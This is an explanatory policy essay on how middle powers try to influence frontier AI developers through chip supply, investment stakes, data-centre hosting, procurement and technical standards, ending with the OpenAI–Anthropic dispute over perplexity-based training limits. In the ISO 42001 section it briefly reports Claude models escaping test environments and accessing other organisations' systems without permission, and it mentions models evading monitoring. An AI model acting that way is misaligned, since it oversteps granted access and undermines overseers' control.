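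Washington added to the partnership that June, when nearly three dozen countries signed a separate AI declaration. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarizes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. The United States, which has the models, used the partnership to influence how other countries govern AI, whereas a supplier with real leverage might have hoped to influence how the United States does.

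In November the United States tried to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. Three days before the signing, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected to vague definitions, the American term "superintelligence" and risks to their regulatory autonomy. The final text makes the last objection easy to understand. It covers software, knowledge, materials, ports, energy networks and digital platforms, and calls for "pro-innovation policy frameworks", the subject of one of five working groups, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). If a government accepted all this, its partners might later object that a strict AI rule or a permissive export rule was out of step with their own.

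Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, including Japan, South Korea, Britain, India and the United Arab Emirates, but no EU member did. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission were expected to sign that week, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 观察者网 in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). The declaration has no common list of controlled technology and no binding limits on exports to China, which helps explain why Congress was still drafting its own controls.

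The funding is also uncertain. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million, little more than the price of one EUV machine, into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no record of how much of that money Congress had approved or the department had spent.

### Has a supplier changed how anyone builds a model?

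No supplier state appears to have obtained a change in how an American developer trains or tests its models. The Netherlands won an exemption from an American rule, and Taiwan won a lower tariff. In October 2025, Nvidia promised to supply more than 260,000 AI processors to the South Korean government and Korean companies. These gains all concern trade or access to equipment. It isn't clear that any of the three governments asked for more.

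Chinese models are a partial exception, because suppliers helped to change how they are trained. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, so Chinese manufacturers have struggled to make good substitutes for the Nvidia chips that American rules restrict. Chinese developers have therefore had to make do with less computing power. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on about 2,000 Nvidia chips with deliberately slowed connections, and its engineers rewrote low-level code to compensate. But the suppliers were carrying out American policy, nobody negotiated the result, and it unintentionally made Chinese developers more efficient.

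Countries that supply chip-making equipment can more easily set conditions on where it goes than on how AI developers behave, largely because the supply chain is long. ASML sells machines to TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia. Nvidia sells the chips to Microsoft or another cloud company, which rents them to a developer. A Dutch demand for longer safety tests, for example, would have to pass through four contracts, and each company along the way would have a reason to drop it. But restrictions on which country may receive the machines concern only the first sale.

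A supplier could enforce its condition more directly by building it into the hardware. Researchers have proposed chips that can prove where they are, or that keep records an inspector could use to tell whether they had been used for a very large training run. Taiwan could in principle require TSMC to include such features in all the advanced AI chips it makes, and every developer that bought them would then be subject to the same check. But Nvidia would have to design the features, and the US government, which Taiwan depends on for weapons, could order it not to.

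## Do investment, data centres and government contracts buy a say?

An investor, a data-centre owner or a customer deals with an AI developer directly, whereas a maker of lithography machines reaches one only through a chain of other companies. Governments without a frontier developer have tried all three roles. State funds from the Gulf and Singapore have invested billions of dollars in American developers, Abu Dhabi is building a very large data centre for OpenAI, and European ministries buy access to models.

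An investment can bring a share of the profits, which gives the investor no power over the company. It can also bring formal rights, such as votes, a board seat, a veto or access to internal information. And it can make the company depend on the investor for future funding, because managers who expect to ask for more money try to keep the investor happy. The foreign state funds seem to have bought mostly a share of the profits.

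### What the state funds own

MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, holds the widest range of stakes. Abu Dhabi conceived the fund in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, and it aims to manage more than $100 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) identifies its chairman as Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser.

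| Investor | State behind it | Known holdings |
|---|---|---|
| MGX | United Arab Emirates | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI |
| GIC | Singapore | Anthropic |
| Temasek | Singapore | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | Anthropic, xAI |
| HUMAIN | Saudi Arabia | xAI |

xAI is now part of SpaceX, so its investors hold shares in a rocket company too.

Some of these funds have had prominent roles. GIC and the investment firm Coatue led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026 (GIC, 2026). GIC also co-led the $65 billion round in May, in which MGX and Temasek were significant investors. Zawya reports that Qatar's fund joined three Anthropic rounds in a row. OpenAI (2026) named MGX as a co-leader of its $122 billion round in March.

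These announcements don't give the size of any state fund's stake, but the size of each round limits what a fund could have bought in it. Anthropic's February round raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation, so all its investors together bought 7.9% of the company. The May round sold 6.7%. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) reported that MGX and at least seven other investors would supply about $10 billion of OpenAI's round. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, that buys the whole group 1.2%. MGX already owned some OpenAI shares, so its total stake is larger than its part of that 1.2%, but probably still a few per cent at most.

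### Who has the votes?

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its public share sale, sets out five classes of stock. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A single Class F share, with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, belongs to a company that the seven co-founders own. A single Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, who use it to elect and remove a majority of the board. Employees receive Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters. Class N shares carry no votes except where the law requires them. Their holders include Amazon and Google, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

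A foreign fund that bought every Class A share on the market would still lose an ordinary vote to the founders. Anthropic warns buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The one exception is that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, it follows the split among Class A holders, whose votes then decide the result. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust's four current members include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the head of a Washington think tank. None of the four represents a foreign government.

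OpenAI has a simpler structure with a similar result. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that all shareholders own the same type of stock, but that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director and can replace them at any time. When this structure took effect in October 2025, the Foundation held only 26% of the company, while Microsoft held about 27% and could not appoint any directors.

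The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained a say in OpenAI's governance without buying stock. They can enforce the law on charities, so OpenAI needed them not to oppose its restructuring and negotiated with them for nearly a year. Delaware's conditions included keeping a safety committee that can halt a model's release, and requiring directors to put the company's mission ahead of profit when they decide on safety. No foreign fund is known to have bought as much influence over releases as the two attorneys general obtained.

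### How American screening discourages foreign rights

Foreign funds have a legal reason not to ask for more say. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews deals that may threaten national security. It can negotiate conditions, and the president can block a deal or force the investor to sell.

The committee can review any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American business. Since a reform in 2018 it can also review much smaller stakes in companies that work with critical technologies or hold sensitive data on more than a million people, which probably covers every frontier developer. A minority stake in such a company falls under these rules if the investor gets any of the following:

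- a board seat, or the right to observe board meetings or nominate a director
- access to important technical information that is not public
- a part in decisions about the technology or the data, other than by voting its shares

A fund that takes only shares can often avoid a review, but one that also asks to see safety test results risks one, even if it owns just 0.5%. The rules therefore push foreign governments towards stakes that bring profits without influence. Certain investors from four allies (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) are exempt from the rules on minority stakes, but investors from the Gulf states and Singapore are not.

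### Golden shares and government stakes

Host states can write themselves stronger rights, and the size of a stake is a poor guide to how strong they are.

| Holder | Company | Economic stake | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Intel | About 10% in August 2025 | No board seat or special information; votes with the board on most matters |
| US government | US Steel | None | Presidential veto over named decisions, such as closing plants or moving production abroad |
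| Chinese state entities | ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary | 1% | One of three board seats |

The US Steel arrangement is a golden share, which lets a government veto certain company decisions regardless of how much of the company it owns. The US government demanded it in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. That September, after Lutnick said the government would use its veto, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois. The government's much more expensive stake in Intel gives it no such power. The closest equivalent is a right to buy more shares cheaply if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories.

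A golden share in an AI developer could let a government veto decisions such as releasing a model above some level of ability or moving its parameters abroad. But a government gets one by having an approval it can withhold, as Washington did when it could block the Nippon deal. A foreign government has no comparable power over OpenAI. It might obtain a golden share in a local company that owns a data centre, though courts in the EU would examine even that closely. The European Court of Justice rejected Britain's golden share in its airports operator in 2003. A year earlier, it had accepted Belgium's in a gas company and a pipeline company, partly because those powers covered only specific assets and the companies could challenge their use in court.

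### Dependence on the next cheque

Anthropic at first refused money from the Gulf, then changed its mind in 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports that Dario Amodei told staff, in a message WIRED obtained, that the investment would enrich "dictators", which he disliked but accepted. He wanted the investments to be "purely financial", but TechRepublic's *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* quotes him conceding that the implicit promise of more money in later rounds could give the investors "some soft power".

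An investor's power depends on whether the company can get the money elsewhere, and by late 2026 Anthropic easily could. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing the data firm PitchBook, reported roughly 300 investors in Anthropic and 230 in OpenAI. Mowshowitz calculates from Anthropic's filing that the company had about $131 billion in hand before it sold shares to the public. If Qatar had refused to join the next round, it would have made little difference to Anthropic.

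Anthropic could become dependent on investors again if its revenue or share price fell sharply. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion, and a fund able to invest $20 billion within a month could then demand a lot in return. An investor can also attach conditions to money it has already promised. Amazon owes $35 billion of its $50 billion investment in OpenAI only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). A state fund could in principle include a safety test in such a milestone, though none is publicly known to have done so, and such a condition might well involve the screening committee again.

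Owning a stake in Anthropic also did not protect the investors' countries last June. MGX, GIC and Qatar's fund had all joined the company's funding round in May. Two weeks later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners and made no exception for shareholders' countries.

### Who runs the data centres outside the United States?

A data centre on its own soil seems to give a government more influence than a few per cent of a company's shares, because the government can send inspectors, change the tax or switch off the electricity. But the company running the site may also answer to another government.

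*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often this happens. The researchers searched 193 countries during 2024, using an AI search tool and checking the sources by hand, and found 775 finished or planned data centre projects outside the United States. Chip counts are public for few projects, so they used investment value, $360 billion in total, as a stand-in for computing capacity.

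American companies ran 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by value, and 56% of the value of projects with reported AI uses. Chinese companies ran 5% by value, though the researchers think this is an undercount. They found no operator for 53% of the projects, which made up 36% of the value. Without those projects, American companies' share of the value is about three-quarters. That share may be too high, since famous American cloud companies are easier to identify than regional firms. The data stop in autumn 2024, before the largest Gulf projects.

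The operator's nationality matters because international law lets a state regulate its own companies abroad. A data centre that Amazon runs in Frankfurt is subject to German law because it is in Germany, and to American law because Amazon is an American company. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a warrant can require American providers to hand over data they store abroad. Richardson and colleagues suggest that Washington could also use operators to keep records of large training runs, verify developers' promises and enforce rules on chips that have already left the country, which is difficult with ordinary export controls.

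They also warn that a legal claim does not guarantee control, which also depends on the company's cooperation, and that other governments may have claims of their own. In July 2025, for example, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

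### Is a data centre like an oilfield?

Anton Leicht argues in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that hosting data centres can give countries real power. He thinks a group of countries able to take 10% of the world's inference capacity offline could raise prices everywhere and hurt others, even if the group had mostly been using that capacity itself. He compares such a group to OPEC countries, whose single-digit shares of world oil supply have often helped them resist superpowers.

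How much prices would rise depends on how easily customers can use less AI. If a 1% price increase makes them use 0.5% less, losing a tenth of supply raises the price by a little over 20%. If it makes them use only 0.1% less, the price more than doubles. Nobody has a dependable estimate of this response for inference. The damage would at least come faster than it would from withholding lithography machines.

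The comparison with oil is weaker in other respects. An exporter that pumps less oil still owns what is in the ground and earns more on each barrel it sells. Idle chips lose value every month, and the gains from higher prices go to the owners of the capacity still running, mostly American companies. Developers could also offset some of the lost capacity by moving chips from research to serving customers. If world capacity doubles every year, growth replaces a lost tenth in less than two months, although the total stays lower than planned.

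Ten per cent is also a large share, because Epoch AI estimates that about 18% of AI compute is outside the United States and China, and hosts would need to coordinate more than half of that. Leicht does write of a coordinated share, but the group would have to include governments as different as those of Japan, France and Saudi Arabia.

The most serious problem for the host is that it can stop a site by turning off the power, but cannot make the site useful without the operator's help. The developer can delete its model's parameters or withhold the decryption keys, the chip supplier can end software support, and the US government can refuse licences for replacement chips. The host would be left with chips that can run open-weight models, which would be useful, especially in an emergency, but it would not have a frontier model. The host could also threaten to turn off the power only once or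 twice before developers built elsewhere.

Leicht makes a more modest claim that holds up better. A host could use a local data centre to enforce a contract for access to models. If the developer stopped serving the host, the host could refuse to let it use the site for anyone else. This could work if the developer broke the contract because another customer offered more money. It would work less well if the US government had ordered the developer to stop, because the host would be punishing a company for obeying its own government, and the company could at most lobby against the order.

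### The Stargate site in Abu Dhabi

The UAE has tried every route at once. It owns shares in the developers, has cheap energy and plenty of capital, and is hosting Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt chip cluster. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that helped found MGX, is building the cluster for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. It is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus that the UAE and US governments announced during President Trump's visit in May 2025. For comparison, Leicht gives 2.2 gigawatts for Project Rainier, Amazon's US site serving Anthropic.

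Washington had started attaching conditions before the campus existed. G42 removed Chinese equipment, including Huawei's, from its systems to reassure American officials, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company and took a seat on its board. Under the 2025 agreement, the UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to those of the United States and to stop American technology from being diverted to other countries. It also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. American companies would run much of the campus.

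The matching promise severely limits the leverage the UAE can gain. It has to pay for at least one gigawatt in America for every gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, so even a huge campus would not make American developers rely more on Abu Dhabi than on the new capacity at home.

The chips then arrived in stages. In November 2025, six months after the announcement, the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. At roughly two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, these would use about 70 megawatts, or 7% of Stargate UAE's capacity. Washington can make new requests each time it considers a further licence.

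Chatham House points out that even the UAE depends on the United States, Nvidia and OpenAI for this project. The UAE has gained chips in numbers that few countries can get, and it may gain skills and tax revenue. It has not visibly gained any right over how OpenAI trains, tests or releases a model. There is no sign that it asked for one, and its aims may be mainly economic.

### Cheap energy, fast permits and developers' expansion abroad

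Electricity may give hosts a better bargaining position than money does. Chatham House considers it plausible that energy will be the main bottleneck for AI by 2030, even in the United States, and thinks energy may be middle powers' strongest source of leverage in building their own AI systems. The Gulf states have cheap fossil fuels. Canada, Sweden and Finland have cold climates, which reduce the energy needed for cooling.

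How much a host country can ask of a foreign investor depends on timing. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described what became known as the obsolescing bargain. Before a company builds a mine, it can choose among countries, so they compete to offer good terms. Once the mine is built, the company cannot move it, so the host can demand more. AI data centres follow this pattern only in part. The building and the power lines stay, but the chips, which make up most of the cost, go out of date within several years. The developer then decides whether to buy new ones for the same site, so the host has to offer good terms again.

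Ireland shows that a host country can set demanding terms for data centres. They used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, and for years the grid operator accepted almost no new ones around Dublin. In December 2025 the energy regulator began allowing new connections again, but new data centres must provide generation or storage to match their demand, and eventually cover 80% of their annual use with additional Irish renewable power. These terms concern electricity, which the regulator understands and has the legal authority to ration. If it refused a grid connection because of how a company tests its models, it would probably lose in court, and the company could train the models elsewhere.

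Leicht would rather use energy and permits to attract developers than to impose conditions on them. He proposes that allied democracies ask American developers what they would need to expand abroad gradually, since moving a whole company isn't feasible. The offer might include permission to build private gas or nuclear plants, quick construction permits, lower corporate tax, investment from pension funds and large government contracts. The allies would have to reassure Washington throughout that nobody was taking its companies away. He hopes a sizeable minority of American developers' computing, business and cooperation with governments will end up in allied countries.

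He argues that developers will keep their most important work in the United States unless they can train abroad at least as freely as at home, so he wants exemptions from copyright and data protection rules for those that expand. A European government that accepted this would waive some of its rules in return for influence that might arrive years later. Whether that is a good trade depends on which activities move. Hosting a data centre used for inference gives a government little insight into how a model was made, whereas a research team that trains models in Toronto or London would be subject to local law while doing the work.

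### What governments get when they buy access

A government can also ask for things as a customer, though one contract rarely matters much financially. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so a ministry paying $100 million a year would supply about 0.15% of it. Governments are still attractive customers because they seldom switch suppliers and their approval reassures others. Several governments could also buy jointly.

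Local hosting has been the easiest term for governments to get. In October 2025 OpenAI began letting British business customers store their data in the UK, and announced that 2,500 Ministry of Justice staff would use ChatGPT. In Germany, OpenAI and the software company SAP agreed to offer models to the public sector through Delos, an SAP subsidiary that runs Microsoft's cloud technology in German data centres. Local hosting protects data and satisfies local law, but it doesn't change the models, and both OpenAI and Microsoft remain American companies.

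Guaranteed access to a model is hard to buy. Britain's 2025 memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI cover public services, infrastructure and cooperation on security research, but they are not legally binding. Even a binding contract would normally excuse a supplier whose own government ordered it to stop service. A copy of the model on the customer's premises gives better protection. Google sells a version of its cloud that can run its Gemini models with no connection to Google or the internet. The German armed forces and NATO's communications agency have bought this kind of disconnected cloud. An order from Washington could stop updates and new versions but could not shut down such a system immediately, so the customer would still have a working model, though it would gradually become outdated.

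Governments have gained testing rights mostly through separate voluntary arrangements, such as the AI Security Institute's, and not as a standard condition of purchase. That seems like a missed opportunity, since a ministry, like any buyer, has reason to ask for proof that a product is safe. But its position weakens once its staff rely on the product. A tax office that has rebuilt its work around one model, for example, cannot easily threaten to stop using it. *The table Carney wants a seat at?* (Newman, 2026) argues that governments increasingly depend on private technology firms for abilities that only national agencies used to have.

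The clearest case of a customer changing a model comes from the host state. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies that refuse less often when handling classified material. Foreign customers have received smaller adjustments. OpenAI, for example, has piloted a version of ChatGPT for Estonian schools that takes account of the local curriculum, but this affects only what pupils in Estonia see.

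## Can technical standards steer what developers build?

A ministry that buys access to a model can ask for a test or a safeguard, but its contract binds only one supplier. A technical standard lets many buyers and regulators ask for the same thing in the same words. It is a published document that sets out requirements, definitions or test methods precisely enough that different people checking the same product reach the same answer. Standards cover screw threads and the strength of bicycle helmets, for example. Committees of engineers write most standards, usually in private organisations, and companies are free to ignore them.

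A standard can become hard to ignore in three ways. Legislators may refer to it in law. Since January 2026, Texas has given some protection from liability to companies that substantially comply with a federal framework for managing AI risk. Buyers may insist on it, as many banks do with ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for information security. Courts and insurers may also treat it as a measure of reasonable care. American insurers helped to finance Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s because they wanted somebody to test electrical equipment for fire risks to the buildings they insured.

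Following common industry practice is not a complete defence in court. In 1932 a US appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time.

### Who writes AI standards, and who votes

Two global organisations, ISO and the IEC, set up a joint committee on AI, SC 42, in 2017. Each participating country has one vote. A draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it, so if 30 countries vote, eight can block a text that the other 22 support. Germany and Ireland each have the same single vote as the United States and China, so European countries have far more votes than either power if they agree with one another. But formal votes come late, and most of the influence belongs to the experts who write drafts and comments over several years.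 Companies pay many of these experts.

CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies from 34 countries, write European AI standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. To pass a formal vote, a standard needs 55% of the votes cast, and the countries in favour must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. Germany's vote therefore counts for more than it does at ISO. The United States has no vote, but American companies can send staff from their European subsidiaries to the national committees.

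NIST, the US standards institute, doesn't hold votes of this kind. It published its AI Risk Management Framework, the one Texas refers to, in January 2023 after workshops and public comment. Because NIST is an agency of the Commerce Department, an American president can influence its work directly. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from the framework.

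### Europe's late standards

The EU gives standards more legal weight than the United States does. When a company follows a "harmonised" standard, authorities must presume that it complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers. For example, the AI Act treats software that ranks job applicants as high-risk. It requires the company selling the software to manage risks and ensure suitable accuracy, but does not specify how. If the company follows the harmonised standard on risk management, a regulator who thinks its methods are inadequate has to prove it. Otherwise, the company has to show that its methods comply with the Act.

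The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a standard has this effect only after CEN and CENELEC publish it, the Commission checks it against the Act, and a reference to it appears in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission requested the standards in 2023. They were due by August 2025, but Euronews (2025) reported in April of that year that they would not be ready until 2026. Adam Leon Smith, a standards specialist, attributed the delay partly to the complexity of the work, limited resources and the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee.

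In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures to speed up their work on standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group to draft six of the most delayed texts and a new target of the fourth quarter of 2026. The law firm CMS reports that the plan also cut stages from the publication process, and that several committee members warned it could undermine consensus. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment in October.

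No AI Act standard appears to have reached the Official Journal by early December 2026. Any standard that CEN and CENELEC publish on their revised schedule will still need the Commission's review. Missing standards were a main reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules by more than a year, so the standards committees helped delay those rules even though they have no power to change the Act.

These standards will have little direct effect on frontier developers. JTC 21 is writing them for high-risk systems, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), while the Code of Practice covers general-purpose models for now. Frontier developers will mostly encounter the standards through customers who need information about a model they are building into, say, recruitment software. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) calls harmonised standards "the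 cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance". Its interviews with 23 European organisations mainly concern companies that develop applications, though Mistral was interviewed too.

### A certificate for the company

Several frontier developers hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 completed in December 2023. The certificate covers a company's management process, not a model's behaviour. The company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor then checks that it does these things.

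Amazon's cloud division announced its certificate in November 2024, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. Google and Microsoft have certificates for some of their AI products. Two companies with the same certificate can sell models that behave very differently, because each company decides how much risk it will accept. Anthropic had been certified for well over a year when it disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. The standard requires a company to handle such failures and learn from them, so the disclosure doesn't mean Anthropic broke it. But a buyer can't tell from the certificate whether a model will stay inside its test environment.

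### From draft to practice: labels on AI-made images

A standard for labelling images has changed developers' products more visibly. In 2021 Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC, Intel, Arm and the photo-verification company Truepic founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), merging two earlier projects. They proposed that every image file carry a signed record of where it came from and how people or software had changed it. Anyone can read the record, and software can use the signature to detect whether somebody has altered it. The coalition published its first full specification in January 2022.

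OpenAI began adding C2PA provenance records to images from DALL·E 3 in February 2024 and joined the C2PA coalition's steering committee that May. Google also joined the committee in 2024 and later added the records to images from Gemini. No law obliged either company to choose this format. The AI Act's transparency rules, which began to apply in August 2026, require providers to mark AI-generated content in a way that machines can detect. The rules don't name C2PA, but developers who had already adopted it had a head start on compliance.

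A screenshot removes the label, as OpenAI warned from the start. The standard also left the models as capable as before, since software can attach the record after a model has made the image. That probably helps explain its success, because companies could adopt it cheaply, without retraining anything or giving up a feature customers wanted. A standard that limited a model's abilities would lack both advantages.

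### Do more seats produce different standards?

Chinese organisations have become much more active in international standards. The US-China Business Council found that the number of ISO technical committees and subcommittees with Chinese secretariats rose by 73% between 2011 and 2020. Secretariats organise a committee's work, so this gives China more say over agendas and timetables. But nationality is a poor guide to interests. The American standards institute, ANSI, runs the secretariat of SC 42, the AI subcommittee, yet its first chair worked for Huawei when appointed, and its first meeting was in Beijing.

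Countries with a strong presence in a standards body have not always got the standards they wanted. In 2019 Huawei and its Chinese partners proposed "New IP", a redesign of the internet's basic protocols, at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency where China was well represented. Western governments and engineers objected, and the agency did not adopt it.

Companies are the largest group in the European committee, JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members in January 2025 and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies. The European Ombudsman has dealt with a complaint about the transparency of CEN and CENELEC and the diversity of JTC 21's experts. The membership count doesn't measure how much each group influenced the final text. Companies also disagree among themselves, and a small developer may want a strict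 rule that a large one opposes.

JTC 21 could have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as the European standard for quality management, which would have pleased companies already certified under it. It drafted a separate standard because the international one helps an organisation manage its own risks, while the AI Act protects the health, safety and rights of people who may never have dealt with that organisation. Many of the same companies took part in the committees behind both standards. The standards differ because the European one had to support the AI Act, so a legislature may gain more by writing a clear mandate than by sending more experts to the committees.

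### One rule-setter or many?

The Brussels effect implies that one jurisdiction sets a rule and others follow. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, thinks Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance suits AI better. Under this theory, jurisdictions have no central authority. They share broad goals such as safety and innovation, choose their own rules, watch one another's results and copy what works. Their rules may become more alike over time, or stay different where conditions differ.

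Crum argues that regulators of AI face much deeper uncertainty than regulators of privacy did, so they have more to learn. He also expects companies to adapt AI applications to each market easily, which weakens the pressure to apply one rule everywhere. The AI Act keeps many options open. It relies on national authorities for high-risk systems and a central office for general-purpose models, and leaves most of the detail to standards bodies and codes. This makes the law hard for other jurisdictions to copy whole, but EU lawmakers can revise it as they learn. Crum presents the two theories as points on a spectrum.

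Crum's description fits the record of the past two years fairly well. California's SB 53 came after the EU's Code and resembles parts of it, and New York then moved its own bill closer to California's. His account of the market fits frontier AI less well, because he expected the market to stay fragmented, and the companies that train frontier models are few and nearly all American or Chinese. Experimentalist governance also requires regulators to see each other's results. In August, the White House reviewed a model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not release it, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Other governments therefore cannot learn from that framework.

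### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a common measure of how capable a model is. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Its log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower score means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

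OpenAI published scores for 13 of its models on part of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when models score between about 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree on what he calls common limits, under which they would promise not to pass a given score until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, supported limits of this general kind. They argue that even perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared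 Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

David Manheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that scores from different companies are not comparable, because Anthropic splits text into many more tokens than OpenAI does. The score is the average of −ln *p* per token, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and −ln *p* adds up to 70 for each. The model that splits the passage into 100 tokens scores 0.70, and the one that splits it into 140 scores 0.50. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would fix this. But the companies would also need a shared test text, and they could easily train on one they had all seen.

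Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss reflects only pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures for some older OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped it first, even though it was the weaker model on Anthropic's measure of overall capability, scoring 137 against 149 for o3.

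Kaplan also argued that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Besides loss, he wants developers to track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

OpenAI's own figures support the objection about reinforcement learning. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit on loss alone would have missed nearly all the progress in between. But Pachocki had proposed combining perplexity with "other measurements", so the two companies may disagree less than the exchange suggests. They still dispute which other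 measurements to use. Kaplan's track the danger more closely but are harder for outsiders to verify. The companies also have a commercial interest in the answer, because a limit binds whichever of them reaches it first.

### What part did governments play?

The US government brought the companies together but let them choose the measure. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, and that the accord mentions legislation only as a later possibility. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Altman cited the accord when he promoted the perplexity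 proposal.

This was consistent with earlier policy. In March the White House had advised Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI and to support industry-led standards, according to ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026). The accord also calls for independent auditors to check companies' controls, but if the companies write the audit criteria too, even independent auditors can end up checking against weak requirements.

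Governments have reason to care which measure is used, because their own may become outdated. California and the EU both identify advanced models by the amount of compute used in training. Mowshowitz quotes a member of the evaluation group METR, speaking personally, who considers perplexity a much better guide than compute alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. As training methods improve, a fixed threshold will miss more of the models that legislators had in mind.

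No government outside the United States appears to have had a role in the perplexity dispute, but the European Commission could take one without new legislation. The AI Act lets the Commission revise the computing threshold as technology changes and request information from developers. It could therefore ask each developer for loss figures on a test text it chooses, and for results for the finished model.

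## What influence comes from researchers and government testers?

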